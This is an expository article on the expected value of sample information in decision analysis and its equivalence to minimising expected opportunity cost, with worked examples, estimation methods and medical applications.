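# The expected value of sample information and its relation to expected opportunity cost

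## Choosing now or taking a sample first

In decision theory and statistics, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the improvement a chooser can expect from taking a sample before deciding among options of uncertain worth. The chooser calculates it before seeing any result. A "sample" is any observation that bears on the choice and may be in error, such as a market survey, a clinical trial or an instrument reading. Because sampling takes time and money, decision analysts use EVSI to judge whether a sample is worth taking, how many to take and what to observe. The expected opportunity cost (EOC) is the average amount by which the chosen option falls short of the truly best one. For a chooser who cares only about average results, maximizing EVSI also minimizes EOC.

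Such problems arise in many fields. *The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) discusses engineers who must act without knowing the properties of a soil or the condition of a machine part, but can pay for measurements first. *Lookahead and Hybrid Sample Allocation Procedures for Multiple Attribute Selection Decisions* (Herrmann and Mehta, 2020) describes a US government office comparing 576 radiation detector designs for airports. A design's value depended partly on how well it detected each of eleven types of radiological or nuclear material. The office had limited resources for testing, so it had to decide how many times to test each design on each material before choosing a design.

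### Options, states and payoffs

The chooser must take exactly one of the available courses of action, called options. The outcome also depends on an unknown fact, called the state. The payoff is what the chooser gets from a given option in a given state.

Take a firm that must decide whether to launch a new product. Demand will be either good or bad, and these are the two states. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

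| | Good demand | Bad demand |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 200 | −100 |
| Do not launch | 0 | 0 |

The choice would be trivial if the firm knew the state, but it has only some idea of how likely each state is. The probabilities it assigns before seeing any new evidence are its prior. Suppose the prior for good demand is 0.5. The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state. Launching has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × (−100) = 50, although the firm would actually either gain 200 or lose 100. Not launching has an expected value of 0. A firm that goes by expected value and has to choose now will therefore launch, despite the even chance of a loss.

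### Adding a market test

Now suppose the firm can run a market test first. The test gives a favourable or an unfavourable report, which matches the true state with probability 0.8, whichever state that is.

After the report the firm revises its prior, and the revised probabilities are its posterior. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

P(state | result) = P(state) × P(result | state) / P(result).

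A favourable report occurs either when demand is good and the test is right, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or when demand is bad and the test is wrong, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The report is therefore favourable with probability 0.5, and the posterior probability of good demand is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. After an unfavourable report, the same calculation gives 0.2.

The 0.8 equals the reliability of the test only because the prior is even. If the firm had begun with a prior of 0.2 for good demand, a favourable report from the same test would have raised it only to 0.5. The theory assumes a chooser who applies Bayes' rule in full, but people tend to revise their opinions less than the rule prescribes. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, recount experiments from the 1960s in which subjects did this.

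The two possible posteriors, 0.8 and 0.2, each arise with probability 0.5, so their average is 0.5, the same as the prior. For every sample and every prior, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior. If a chooser expected the evidence to raise the probability on average, they would already have raised it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) uses this property to define information as a distribution of possible posteriors whose average is the prior, citing the statistician David Blackwell's 1953 work for this approach.

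*Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002) sets out the whole problem as a decision tree with four moves. The chooser first picks an experiment (for the firm, whether to run the test), and chance then produces the sample result (the report). Next, the chooser picks an option (whether to launch), and finally the true state comes to light (customers' actual demand). Choosing now is one of the possibilities at the first move. Raiffa called it the "null experiment" in an interview with Fienberg (2008), *The Early Statistical Years*.

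The firm has to commit to the test before seeing the report, but it can wait for the report before deciding whether to launch. The example also assumes that the test doesn't change the rest of the problem, so the product will still gain 200 or lose 100, and no rival will enter the market first while the firm waits. The cost of the test is treated separately and weighed against the test's value.

The tree contains two chance events, the test result and the level of demand, and the firm needs probabilities for both. The oldest objection to this approach came from classical statisticians, who, by Raiffa's account, accepted only probabilities of sample results given an assumed state. They would have accepted the 0.8 in the example, which describes how the test behaves, but not the 0.5, which describes what somebody believes. Raiffa's colleagues at Columbia University in the 1950s held that judgements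 on which people differ had no place in a science. The statistician Leonard Savage replied that it was better to build on shifting sands than on a void. Without the 0.5, the firm cannot calculate how likely a favourable report is, or how likely good demand is after one, so it cannot put an expected value on the test in advance.

Raiffa and his students collected priors from working experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford, and found that the experts were mostly overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time contained it only about a third of the time. This overconfidence matters particularly for sampling, because someone who starts out too certain will give too little weight to the sample.

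### Attitudes to risk

So far the firm has maximised expected money, which makes it risk-neutral. It regards an even chance of gaining 200 or losing 100 as exactly as good as a sure 50. Many people and firms are risk-averse and would prefer the sure 50. Daniel Bernoulli noticed in 1738, as Smith and von Winterfeldt relate, that people who buy insurance are not maximising expected money. He proposed that they maximise expected utility, which grows more slowly than money does.

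A utility function assigns a number to every amount of money so that the chooser always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. If its graph is a straight line, expected utility and expected money rank options in the same order, and the chooser is risk-neutral. If the graph is concave, each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, and the chooser is risk-averse.

The size of the effect is easiest to see in money, using the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as the uncertain prospect. Its utility equals the expected utility of the prospect, so CE(W) = U⁻¹(E[U(W)]), where W is the prospect and U the utility function.

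Suppose the firm owns assets of 200 before the launch and its utility is the square root of its total assets. Launching leaves it with either 400 or 100, which have utilities of 20 and 10. The average utility is 15, which is also the utility of having 225 for certain. Launching is therefore worth a certain gain of 25 to the firm. This is half the expected gain of 50 because the firm is risk-averse, but it is still positive, so the firm launches.

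With the logarithmic utility that Bernoulli favoured, the curve bends more sharply. The average of the logarithms of 400 and 100 is the logarithm of 200, so the certainty equivalent of launching is a gain of 0 and the firm is indifferent between launching and not launching. All three cases have the same payoffs and prior, and differ only in the firm's attitude to risk.

One argument for maximising expected utility is that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms will do so. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in the 1940s for cases where the probabilities are given, and Savage extended the result in 1954 to cases where the chooser has to supply them. Not everyone has found the axioms compelling. In 1953 Maurice Allais put forward a set of choices in which many people break them, as Savage himself did at first. Savage responded by reconsidering his answers and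 kept the theory.

### The chooser's well-being

A sample has value if it leaves the chooser better off, which can be measured in more than one way. David Lawrence, an economist of information, does not specify a measure in his definition. Herrmann and Mehta report that in *The Economic Value of Information* (1999), he defines the value of samples as the "expected gain in the decision-maker's well-being" that they bring about.

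"Well-being" here means only what the chooser is trying to increase, measured on the same scale as the payoffs. For the firm this is profit or the utility of profit, and for a health service it is mostly other people's health.

The word "expected" in Lawrence's definition also matters, because a sample can lead to a worse decision. There is a 0.1 probability that demand is good but the market test gives an unfavourable report. A firm that trusts the report will stay out and forgo the 200 it would have earned by launching untested. The definition averages over all such cases, good and bad, using the probabilities the chooser assigns before sampling.

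The value of a sample is most commonly measured in money. Friedli and colleagues state that the simplest form of this measure assumes that every consequence has a monetary equivalent and that utility is linear in money. Under these assumptions, the value of a sample is the difference between two expected amounts of money, which the chooser can compare directly with the sample's cost. If the chooser is risk-averse, the first assumption can still hold but the second fails. In that case, Herrmann and Mehta use the difference between two certainty equivalents, which is also a sum of money.

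One can also leave the gain in units of utility, a measure that Herrmann and Mehta, following Lawrence, call the utility increment and describe as feasible but non-traditional. It requires a utility function but no monetary values, so it suits a choice such as theirs among detectors, where the payoff is a score built from several physical measurements. Its weakness is that the units have no meaning by themselves, since multiplying every utility by ten leaves the choices unchanged but makes every utility increment ten times as large. The increments can therefore rank samples for a single decision, which is all Herrmann and Mehta need because their number of samples is fixed and all samples cost the same. They cannot be used to judge whether a sample is worth 5,000 dollars, and they are unreliable for comparing samples across different decisions. Abbas and Hazen, in *On the Value of Information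 Across Decision Problems*, prove that such a ranking is guaranteed to agree with a ranking by price only if the utility function is a straight line.

In medicine the payoff is often health. A common unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life weighted by how good the patient's health is during it. Treatments also cost money, so analysts need a rate of exchange, and *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives the usual formula:

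net benefit = λQ − C,

where Q is the health effect, C the cost and λ the amount that the payer will spend for one unit of health. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, a British study of 24 possible designs for a trial of an online weight-maintenance programme, uses a threshold of £20,000 per QALY. At that rate a treatment that adds half a QALY and costs £6,000 more than the alternative has a net benefit of £4,000. Dividing by λ expresses the same result as 0.2 of a QALY.

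Using net benefit involves an assumption about risk as well as one about prices. Health economists ordinarily recommend the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, and *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) gives risk neutrality as the condition for doing so. Under risk neutrality, a one-in-ten chance of ten QALYs counts as much as one QALY for certain. A large public payer that spreads its risks over many treatments may accept this, but it is much less clear that a single patient would.

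The payoff need not be money. In an example from *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, the payoff is the probability of a cure, which averages 0.65 for a new treatment and 0.55 for the standard one, with considerable uncertainty around both figures. A risk-neutral chooser picks the new treatment, and the value of a further trial would be the expected increase in the probability of a cure. Someone would still have to decide what a cure is worth to weigh that increase against the cost of the trial.

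### Where the idea came from

The value of information was first measured in money. According to Abbas and Hazen, Robert Schlaifer's *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* (1959) treated it as an expected monetary gain. Schlaifer had trained as a classical historian, and the Harvard Business School gave him its statistics course when the only professor who taught it retired. Raiffa told Fienberg that Schlaifer read the standard authorities and concluded that they did not address a businessman's main problem, how to make decisions under uncertainty. He then worked out his own decision theory, based on subjective probabilities.

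Raiffa arrived at Harvard in 1957 and taught Schlaifer calculus and linear algebra. Raiffa's model problem was how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown, and he saw sampling as a way to get better probabilities for that demand. Their 1961 book, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, expressed the value of information in terms of expected utility.

In 1967 Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who had introduced the name "decision analysis" the year before, treated the value of information as its buying price, the most that the chooser should pay for it. For a risk-neutral chooser this price equals Schlaifer's expected gain in money, but for a risk-averse one the two can differ.

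## How the value of a sample is calculated before it is seen

A risk-neutral firm should pay up to the expected gain for its market test, and it needs to know that gain before it orders the test. It can calculate the figure from what it already has: the payoffs, the prior and the reliability of the test. Let f(d, θ) be the payoff of option d in state θ, and let y be the result of the sample. Then

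EVSI = E_y[ max_d E(f(d, θ) | y) ] − max_d E(f(d, θ)).

The first term is easiest to read from the inside out. E(f(d, θ) | y) is the expected payoff of option d under the posterior that follows result y. The chooser will take the option with the highest expected payoff, so max_d takes the maximum over the options. Because the chooser does not yet know y, E_y averages these maximums over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The second term is the expected payoff of the best option if the chooser decides now. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2016), in *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information*, state the formula in this form for clinical trials, where the options are treatments and the payoff is net benefit.

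Both terms contain an average and a maximum, and they differ only in which is taken first. A chooser who has the sample can pick an option after seeing the result, but otherwise has to pick one option for every possible result.

### Working through the launch example

Decision analysts call the calculation preposterior analysis, because it deals with posteriors before there is a sample to produce them. Fleischhacker, Fok and colleagues (2023), in *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process*, credit the method to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book. It has six steps:

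1. List every result the sample could give.
2. Find the probability of each result, adding up the ways it can occur in each state.
3. Use Bayes' rule to find the posterior after each result.
4. Find the option with the highest expected payoff under each posterior.
5. Average these highest payoffs, using the probabilities from step 2 as weights.
6. Subtract the expected payoff of the best option under the prior.

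For the firm's market test, which is right with probability 0.8, the first four steps give the following, with payoffs in thousands of dollars:

| Report | Probability | Posterior for good demand | Expected payoff of launching | Best choice | Payoff of best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.5 | 0.8 | 140 | Launch | 140 |
| Unfavourable | 0.5 | 0.2 | −40 | Do not launch | 0 |

In thousands of dollars, launching is worth 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × (−100) = 140 after a favorable test result and 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × (−100) = −40 after an unfavorable one. Not launching is worth 0, so it is the better choice after an unfavorable result. Each result has probability 0.5, so deciding after the test is worth 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 0 = 70. Launching untested is worth 50, so the EVSI is 20, or 20,000 dollars.

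Counting only the cases where the report changes the decision gives the same answer. A firm that would otherwise launch stays out only when the report is unfavourable. This avoids a loss of 100 with probability 0.4 and forgoes a profit of 200 with probability 0.1, so the expected gain is 40 − 20 = 20.

The value of a perfect test follows from a similar formula:

EVPI = E[ max_d f(d, θ) ] − max_d E(f(d, θ)).

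A firm that learned the true state would launch if demand were good and stay out if it were bad, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100. The EVPI is therefore 50. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 20, or two fifths of the EVPI.

### Results that change the choice

There is another way to write EVSI, which Friedli and colleagues set beside the usual one. Let d₀ be the option the chooser would take without the sample. Then

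EVSI = E_y[ max_d E(f(d, θ) | y) − E(f(d₀, θ) | y) ].

The two forms are equal because the posteriors average to the prior, so the posterior expected payoffs of d₀ average to its prior expected payoff. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the value of one result. It is zero if d₀ is still the best option after that result, and positive if another option is now better. The favourable report is worth 0, since the firm would have launched anyway. The unfavourable report is worth 40, because it replaces an expected loss of 40 with 0. Each report has probability 0.5, so the expected value of the sample is again 20.

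The good news raises the firm's expected profit from 50 to 140, but it is worth nothing because the firm would have earned that profit without reading the report.

*The value of information*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with more possible results. Someone is deciding whether to sell ice cream on a beach tomorrow. Selling will bring in 50 if at least 30% of the people there buy, and will lose 200 otherwise. The seller regards every proportion of buyers as equally likely, so selling has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 200 = −25, and the prior choice is to stay at home, which pays 0. If the seller learns that 6 out of 10 people on the beach bought ice cream today, the probability that at least 30% will buy tomorrow rises to 0.978 and the expected payoff of selling rises to 44.5. The seller will now go, so the result is worth 44.5. If only 4 out of 10 bought, the probability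 is 0.79 and the expected payoff is −2.5. This result is worth nothing, even though it raises the expected payoff of selling by 22.5, because the seller still stays at home.

To calculate the EVSI of asking ten people, the seller has to consider every count from 0 to 10. Under this prior all eleven counts are equally likely, as Heath and colleagues show for a drug trial with the same prior. The seller goes ahead if the count is 5 or more, and averaging over all eleven counts gives an EVSI of about 24.9. The EVPI is 0.7 × 50 = 35.

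An unfavorable sample result also has no value if it leaves the best choice unchanged. In another example from the same notes, a shop can stock 100 units of a product, 50 units or none. Before sampling, the best choice is 50 units, with an expected payoff of 7.8. The shop can first watch whether one customer buys. If the customer does not, the expected payoff of stocking 50 falls to 6.76, but this is still the best choice, so the result has no value. If the customer buys, which has probability 0.26, the expected payoff of stocking 100 is 3.23 higher than that of stocking 50. Watching one customer is therefore worth 0.26 × 3.23, or about 0.84.

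A sample is worth nothing if none of its possible results would change the choice, even though it provides evidence. Suppose the firm's market test were right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. An unfavourable report would lower the probability of good demand from 0.5 to 0.4, but launching would still be worth 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20. The firm would launch after either report, so it should not pay anything for the test. In general, if the test is right with probability r, launching after an unfavourable report is worth 200 − 300r, which is negative only when r is above 2/3. Above that point, the EVSI is 150r − 100, rising linearly to the EVPI of 50 at r = 1.

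### Lower and upper limits

EVSI is never negative for a chooser who maximises the expected value of f and gets the sample free. For every result y,

max_d E(f(d, θ) | y) ≥ E(f(d₀, θ) | y),

because d₀ is one of the options in the maximum. Now average both sides over the results. The left side becomes the first term of the EVSI formula. The right side becomes E(f(d₀, θ)), again because the posteriors average to the prior, and this is the second term of the formula, since d₀ was the best prior choice. The first term is therefore at least as large as the second. They are equal only if d₀ remains a best option after every result that can occur.

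Informally, a chooser who receives a free sample can always ignore it and act as they would have without it. The proof holds whatever f measures, so if f is utility, it also covers a risk-averse chooser, with the gain in units of utility. It assumes, as before, that the chooser applies Bayes' rule in full and that sampling changes nothing else in the problem.

Heath and colleagues point out that thinking through a trial's possible results, without collecting the data, cannot change which treatment looks best now, because averaging each treatment's expected net benefit over those results gives its current expected net benefit.

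The upper limit has a similar proof. For every result y,

max_d E(f(d, θ) | y) ≤ E( max_d f(d, θ) | y ),

because picking the best option separately for each state is at least as good as picking one option for all of them. Averaging over y and subtracting the value of choosing now gives EVSI ≤ EVPI. For a risk-neutral chooser both are amounts of money, and the limit is a quick way to reject expensive studies. If somebody offers the firm any market research at all for 60,000 dollars, the firm can refuse without asking how reliable it is.

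EVPI is often far more than a real study could be worth, since a study usually informs only some of the unknowns. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) describes a closer upper limit on the value of such a study, the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). This is the expected gain from learning those unknowns exactly while the others stay uncertain.

### Comparing two sources in every decision

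EVSI ranks two tests for one particular decision. David Blackwell proved in 1951, and generalised in 1953, a theorem about when one source of information is at least as good as another in all decisions. It uses the idea of garbling. Source B is a garbling of source A if somebody who saw only A's result, and knew nothing more about the state, could produce B's result from it with the help of a random device. In symbols, there are probabilities g(b | a), the same in every state, such that

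P(b | θ) = Σ_a g(b | a) P(a | θ).

By Blackwell's theorem, A's EVSI is at least as high as B's for every prior, set of options and payoff function if and only if B is a garbling of A.

A firm with the 0.8 test can imitate a market test that is right with probability 0.7 by reversing one report in six at random, since 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7. The weaker test is therefore a garbling of the stronger one, and no firm should prefer it, regardless of payoffs. In the launch example, the weaker test is worth 5, compared with 20 for the stronger one.

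One half of the theorem is easy to see. If B is a garbling of A, the owner of A can always imitate B's result and act on that, so A must be worth at least as much as B. The other half, which is harder to prove, is that B is worth more in some decision if it is not a garbling of A.

A different test always gives a favourable report when demand is good, but also gives one half the time when demand is bad. In the launch example this test is worth 25, slightly more than the 0.8 test, because it never leads the firm to abandon a good launch. If a failed launch would lose 500 instead of 100, the firm would not launch without a test. The 0.8 test is then worth 30, since a favourable report makes launching worth 60 and occurs half the time. The other test is worth nothing, because its favourable report raises the probability of good demand only to 2/3, which is too low to justify risking 500. Neither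 test is a garbling of the other, and which one is worth more depends on the payoffs.

Most pairs of sources are like this, so a chooser usually has to calculate EVSI for the decision at hand. The theorem does settle the common case of comparing a larger sample with a smaller one. Anyone with 100 observations can throw away 50 of them, so the smaller sample is a garbling of the larger one, and free extra observations never lower EVSI.

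### Nested simulation

The market test has two possible results and demand has two possible states. A clinical trial has too many possible results to list, and Heath and colleagues mention health-economic models with over 1,000 uncertain quantities. Exact formulas exist for a few combinations of prior, data and payoff, including some with normally distributed data. Fleischhacker and colleagues add one for whole-number data, such as the demand for a product, where the loss from a wrong forecast grows with the square of the error. In their example, three observations are worth 2.08, while an unlimited number would be worth 3.81. Such cases are exceptions, and Fleischhacker and colleagues quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that the question of sample size "is embarrassingly difficult to answer".

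The standard alternative is nested simulation, which follows the steps of preposterior analysis with random draws in place of exact sums:

1. Draw a state at random from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set that the study might produce in that state.
3. Draw M states from the posterior given that data set. Average the payoff of each option over these draws and record the highest average.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for N data sets and average the recorded values.
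5. Subtract the expected payoff of the best option under the prior.

With 1,000 data sets and 1,000 draws for each, the analyst has to run the payoff model a million times. Drawing from the posterior can also require a long simulation for each data set. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013), in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, say researchers had published few EVSI analyses because of these difficulties.

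Step 3 also introduces an upward bias. Each average contains random error, and the maximum tends to pick an option whose average has come out too high. An option whose average has come out too low gets passed over, so the errors do not cancel. The launch example shows how large the effect can be. If the simulation uses M draws for each report, and the analyst knows the prior value of 50 exactly, the estimates of EVSI come out on average as follows:

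| Draws for each report (M) | Average estimate of EVSI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 10 | 21.8 |
| Unlimited | 20 |

With a single draw, the simulation picks the best option for that draw as though it were the true state, so it estimates EVPI. More draws bring the estimate down towards the correct value.

The term that the analyst subtracts in step 5 is also biased upward if it comes from simulation, and this lowers the final estimate. Goda (2018), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, therefore concludes that the direction of the total error is uncertain for EVPPI, which has the same nested structure as EVSI. The bias in the subtracted term is usually the easier of the two to reduce, because doing so takes only more draws from the prior.

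Removing the bias from step 3 takes many extra draws. In an ordinary simulation, halving the error takes four times as many draws, but Goda shows that nested simulation needs more. If the analyst makes M and N equal, halving the error can take sixteen times as many draws. If the analyst balances M and N better and the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M, it takes eight times as many.

Goda's remedy is multilevel simulation. The analyst makes many estimates with few inner draws, then estimates a series of corrections, each of which is the average change when the number of inner draws doubles. Because the estimates before and after doubling share the same draws, the later corrections vary little, and the analyst needs few samples of the corrections that use many inner draws. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (2019) applies this to EVSI and reports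 that it takes considerably less computation than nested simulation. According to *MiniMMD* (2026), the multilevel method needs on the order of 10,000 evaluations for an error of 0.01, but nested simulation is still the most widely used method for problems of this kind.

The average over data sets in step 4 can be inaccurate even when every posterior is exact, if few results would change the choice. Friedli and colleagues study a structure that has a 0.007 probability of failing, which would cost 1,000,000. An engineer can measure its strength and then either leave it alone or pay for work that removes the risk entirely. If the work costs 250,000, it is worth doing only when the posterior probability of failure exceeds a quarter. Very few simulated measurements raise the probability that high, so the estimate depends on a handful of them. Friedli and colleagues simulated these measurements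 more often than they would really occur and gave each one correspondingly less weight. With 100 simulated measurements, the typical error was 122, compared with 398 for a sample spread evenly over the possible values.

### Regression and moment matching

Regression estimates posterior expected payoffs without Bayes' rule or the inner draws from the posterior. Suppose an analyst simulates 10,000 product launches, each time drawing the level of demand from the prior and then a report from the market test. About 5,000 of the reports will be favourable, and demand will be good in about 4,000 of those cases. The average payoff of launching across the 5,000 cases is therefore about 140, which is the posterior expected payoff after a favourable report.

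Grouping works here because there are only two reports. When the data are continuous, no two simulated data sets are alike and there are no groups to average over. Strong and colleagues fit a curve instead. The analyst draws K states from the prior, calculates the payoff of each option in each state and simulates one data set per state. Next, the analyst reduces each data set to a short summary T(y), such as the difference in average outcome between two treatments, and fits a regression for each option:

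f(d, θ) = g_d(T(y)) + error.

If the summary keeps all the relevant information, the fitted curve g_d estimates the posterior expected payoff of option d. The EVSI is then the highest fitted value for each data set, averaged over the data sets, minus the highest of the options' average fitted values. Health economists usually have the draws and payoffs already, because they run the same simulation to report how uncertain their results are.

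The method can misestimate the sample's value in two ways. A summary that leaves out relevant information is a garbling of the data, so it makes the sample look less valuable than it is. A curve that is too flexible makes the sample look more valuable than it is, because the curve fits the random errors as well as the trend, and taking the maximum then tends to select options whose values the errors have inflated. A curve that passed through every point would give the EVPI, just as a single inner draw does.

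The simulated data also need to have the flaws that the real data will have. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (Benetti, Baio and Heath, 2026) compares randomised trials with observational studies, in which patients' characteristics influence which treatment they get. The analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to patients who were unlikely to receive the treatment they did, but the corrected estimate is less precise. In the paper's model of a choice between two chemotherapy treatments, an observational study needed about 2,250 patients to match the EVSI of a randomised trial with 1,000. A standard sample-size correction gave 1,792, which was too few. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (Benetti, Baio and Heath, 2026) likewise finds that making up for missing outcomes takes more extra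 patients than standard methods suggest.

Moment matching, the method of Heath and colleagues, keeps a small amount of nested simulation. To calculate EVSI for two options, it is enough to know how the posterior expected difference in payoff between them varies from one result to another. This distribution has the same mean as the prior distribution of the difference but is narrower, because a sample leaves some uncertainty behind. Heath and colleagues approximate it by taking the prior draws and moving each one towards the mean by the same proportion. A draw x becomes

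a·x + (1 − a)·m, where a² = 1 − (average posterior variance) / (prior variance)

and m is the prior mean. In the launch example the payoffs of launching are 200 and −100, which lie 150 on either side of the mean of 50. The posterior expected payoffs, 140 and −40, lie 90 on either side. Here a is 0.6 and the method is exact.

It is usually only approximate, and Heath and colleagues recommend it for samples of more than about 20 observations. Its advantage is that the analyst needs to simulate only the average posterior variance, which tends to be similar from one data set to the next. Heath and colleagues estimate that about 30 nested simulations are enough, compared with at least 600 for the standard method.

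Li, Jalal and Heath (2025), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation*, combine regression with a related shortcut. They express the information in the prior as a number of observations, n₀. A sample of n observations then moves the estimate a fraction n/(n + n₀) of the way from the prior mean to the sample mean, so the same n₀ works for every sample size. In each of four test cases with known answers, finding n₀ by regression took about 0.01 minutes, while simulating the posteriors took 13 to 38 minutes. In the case where the methods disagreed most, the correct n₀ was 20, regression gave 20.9 and full simulation gave 22.5.

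### Two medical applications

In *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone*, Vervaart, de Jonge and colleagues (2026) used regression to estimate the value of a possible trial of treatments for older patients who have just had a stroke. The eight options were standard care and every combination of three drugs that might prevent infections and fever. An earlier trial with 1,493 patients had left the choice very uncertain. At €50,000 per QALY, giving all three drugs had the highest expected net benefit, but only a 34% chance of being the best option.

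The EVPI was €8,959 per patient treated. To find the EVSI of a new trial, Vervaart and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets for each of four sample sizes. A trial with 160 patients, or 20 for each option, was worth €1,697 per patient treated, about a fifth of the EVPI. A trial with 4,000 patients was worth €7,549, or 84% of the EVPI. The EVSI could come this close to its limit because the trial would measure how disabled patients were after 90 days under each treatment, which mattered most to the choice. The EVPPIs for long-term care costs, later strokes and death rates were small.

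The value of a trial can depend as much on what it records as on how many patients it enrols. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimates the value of a further trial with 1,267 participants to study whether testing people listed as allergic to penicillin is worthwhile. If the trial recorded only clinical outcomes, its EVSI would be £249 per patient. Recording costs and quality of life for the same participants would raise it to £3,097.

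## Why maximising expected value and minimising expected opportunity cost give the same choice

EVSI measures how far a chooser can expect a sample to raise the payoff. It is also possible to start from the best payoff the chooser could have had and measure how far the actual choice falls short. The opportunity cost of option d in state θ is

OC(d, θ) = max_d′ f(d′, θ) − f(d, θ),

where the first term is the payoff of the option that is best in that state. *Monografía de Estadística Bayesiana* (2023) gives the same definition under the name "pérdida de oportunidad", or opportunity loss. For the product launch, in thousands of dollars, the opportunity costs are:

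| | Good demand | Bad demand |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 100 |
| Do not launch | 200 | 0 |

A firm that stays out when demand is good has an opportunity cost of 200, although its accounts show no loss.

### The derivation

Averaging the definition over the chooser's probabilities for the states gives the expected opportunity cost:

EOC(d) = E[ max_d′ f(d′, θ) ] − E[ f(d, θ) ].

The first term is the expected payoff of always making the right choice. With an even prior, this is 100 for both options. Launching has an expected payoff of 50, so its EOC is 100 − 50 = 50. Staying out has an expected payoff of 0, so its EOC is 100. Each extra dollar of expected payoff lowers the EOC by a dollar, so the option with the highest expected payoff always has the lowest EOC.

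The same holds for choosing what to sample. Let d(y) be the option that the chooser will take after result y. The EOC of the whole plan is then

E[ max_d′ f(d′, θ) ] − E[ f(d(y), θ) ].

The first term does not depend on the sample, because a market test changes neither the payoffs nor the prior probability of good demand. The plan with the highest expected payoff therefore has the lowest EOC. EVSI is that expected payoff minus the value of the best choice now, which is fixed, so the sample with the highest EVSI also leaves the lowest EOC. Herrmann and Mehta state this equivalence for a risk-neutral chooser. For a risk-averse chooser, it holds in utility rather than money.

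If samples cost money, maximising the expected payoff net of that cost is the same as minimising the sampling cost plus the EOC. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, use this equivalence to turn one problem into the other, and identify the constant that links them as the EVPI. That is correct in their example because the best choice now is worth 0. In general, the constant is the expected payoff of always choosing the option that turns out best, which is 100 in the launch example, where the EVPI is 50.

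The step also requires that the cost of sampling can be subtracted directly from the payoff of the decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* introduces opportunity loss and the value of information together, at the start of its part on additive utilities.

### Three identities

Let d₀ again be the best choice without a sample. Three results follow from the derivation:

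1. EVPI = EOC(d₀).
2. EVSI = EOC(d₀) − (average EOC of the best choice after the sample).
3. Average EOC of the best choice after the sample = EVPI − EVSI.

The first identity holds because EVPI and EOC(d₀) are both the expected payoff of always making the right decision minus the expected payoff of d₀. Bajpai (2024) checks this in *Business Statistics* with an example where the expected payoff is 2,500 with perfect information and 1,400 without it, and the difference of 1,100 equals the expected opportunity loss. The second identity subtracts one EOC from another, and the constant they share cancels, leaving the difference in expected payoff. The third identity follows from combining the first two.

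In the launch example, the best choice before the market test is to launch, which has an EOC of 50, equal to the EVPI. After a favourable report the firm launches, and with probability 0.2 this is a mistake that costs 100, so the EOC is 20. After an unfavourable report it stays out, and with probability 0.2 this is a mistake that costs 200, so the EOC is 40. The two reports are equally likely, so the average EOC after the test is 30. The fall from 50 to 30 equals the EVSI of 20.

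*The value of information* has an example with more results, of a car dealer deciding whether to hire a salesperson. A great one would bring in 60,000, a good one 15,000 and a poor one −30,000, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Hiring has an expected payoff of 1,500, so the dealer would hire. The only possible mistake is hiring a poor salesperson, so both the EOC and the EVPI are 0.4 × 30,000 = 12,000. The dealer can first give the candidate a short trial, in which a great, good or poor salesperson would sell 2, 1 or 0.5 cars on average. The dealer should then hire anyone who sells at least one car. This trial has an EVSI of about 3,707, which leaves an EOC of 8,293.

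The remaining EOC of 8,293 comes from two kinds of mistake. About 4,722 comes from poor salespeople who happen to sell a car, and about 3,571 from great or good ones who happen to sell none. Because EOC cannot fall below zero, the dealer can tell from it how much there is still to gain, which the expected payoff of 5,207 after the trial would not show. In the stroke study by Vervaart and colleagues, the same subtraction leaves an EOC of €7,262 per patient treated after a trial with 160 patients, and €1,410 after one with 4,000.

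### Comparing the right two choices

*How to Measure Anything*, a summary of Douglas Hubbard's book on measurement in business, describes an advertising campaign that will make $40 million if it works and lose $5 million if it fails. Experts put the chance of failure at 40%. The EOC of approving the campaign is 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million, and the EOC of rejecting it is 0.6 × $40 million = $24 million. The summary defines the expected value of information as the difference between the EOC "before and after a measurement". A common mistake is to compare other EOCs instead.

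That definition doesn't specify which option's EOC to use, or whether to average over the possible results. In the example, each option has its own EOC. The $22 million difference between them is how much better approving is than rejecting now, in expected value, and doesn't depend on any measurement. The company would approve the campaign today, so the EOC before the measurement is $2 million. The EOC after the measurement is that of the best option given each result, averaged over the possible results. Perfect information would reduce this to zero, so the EVPI is $2 million.

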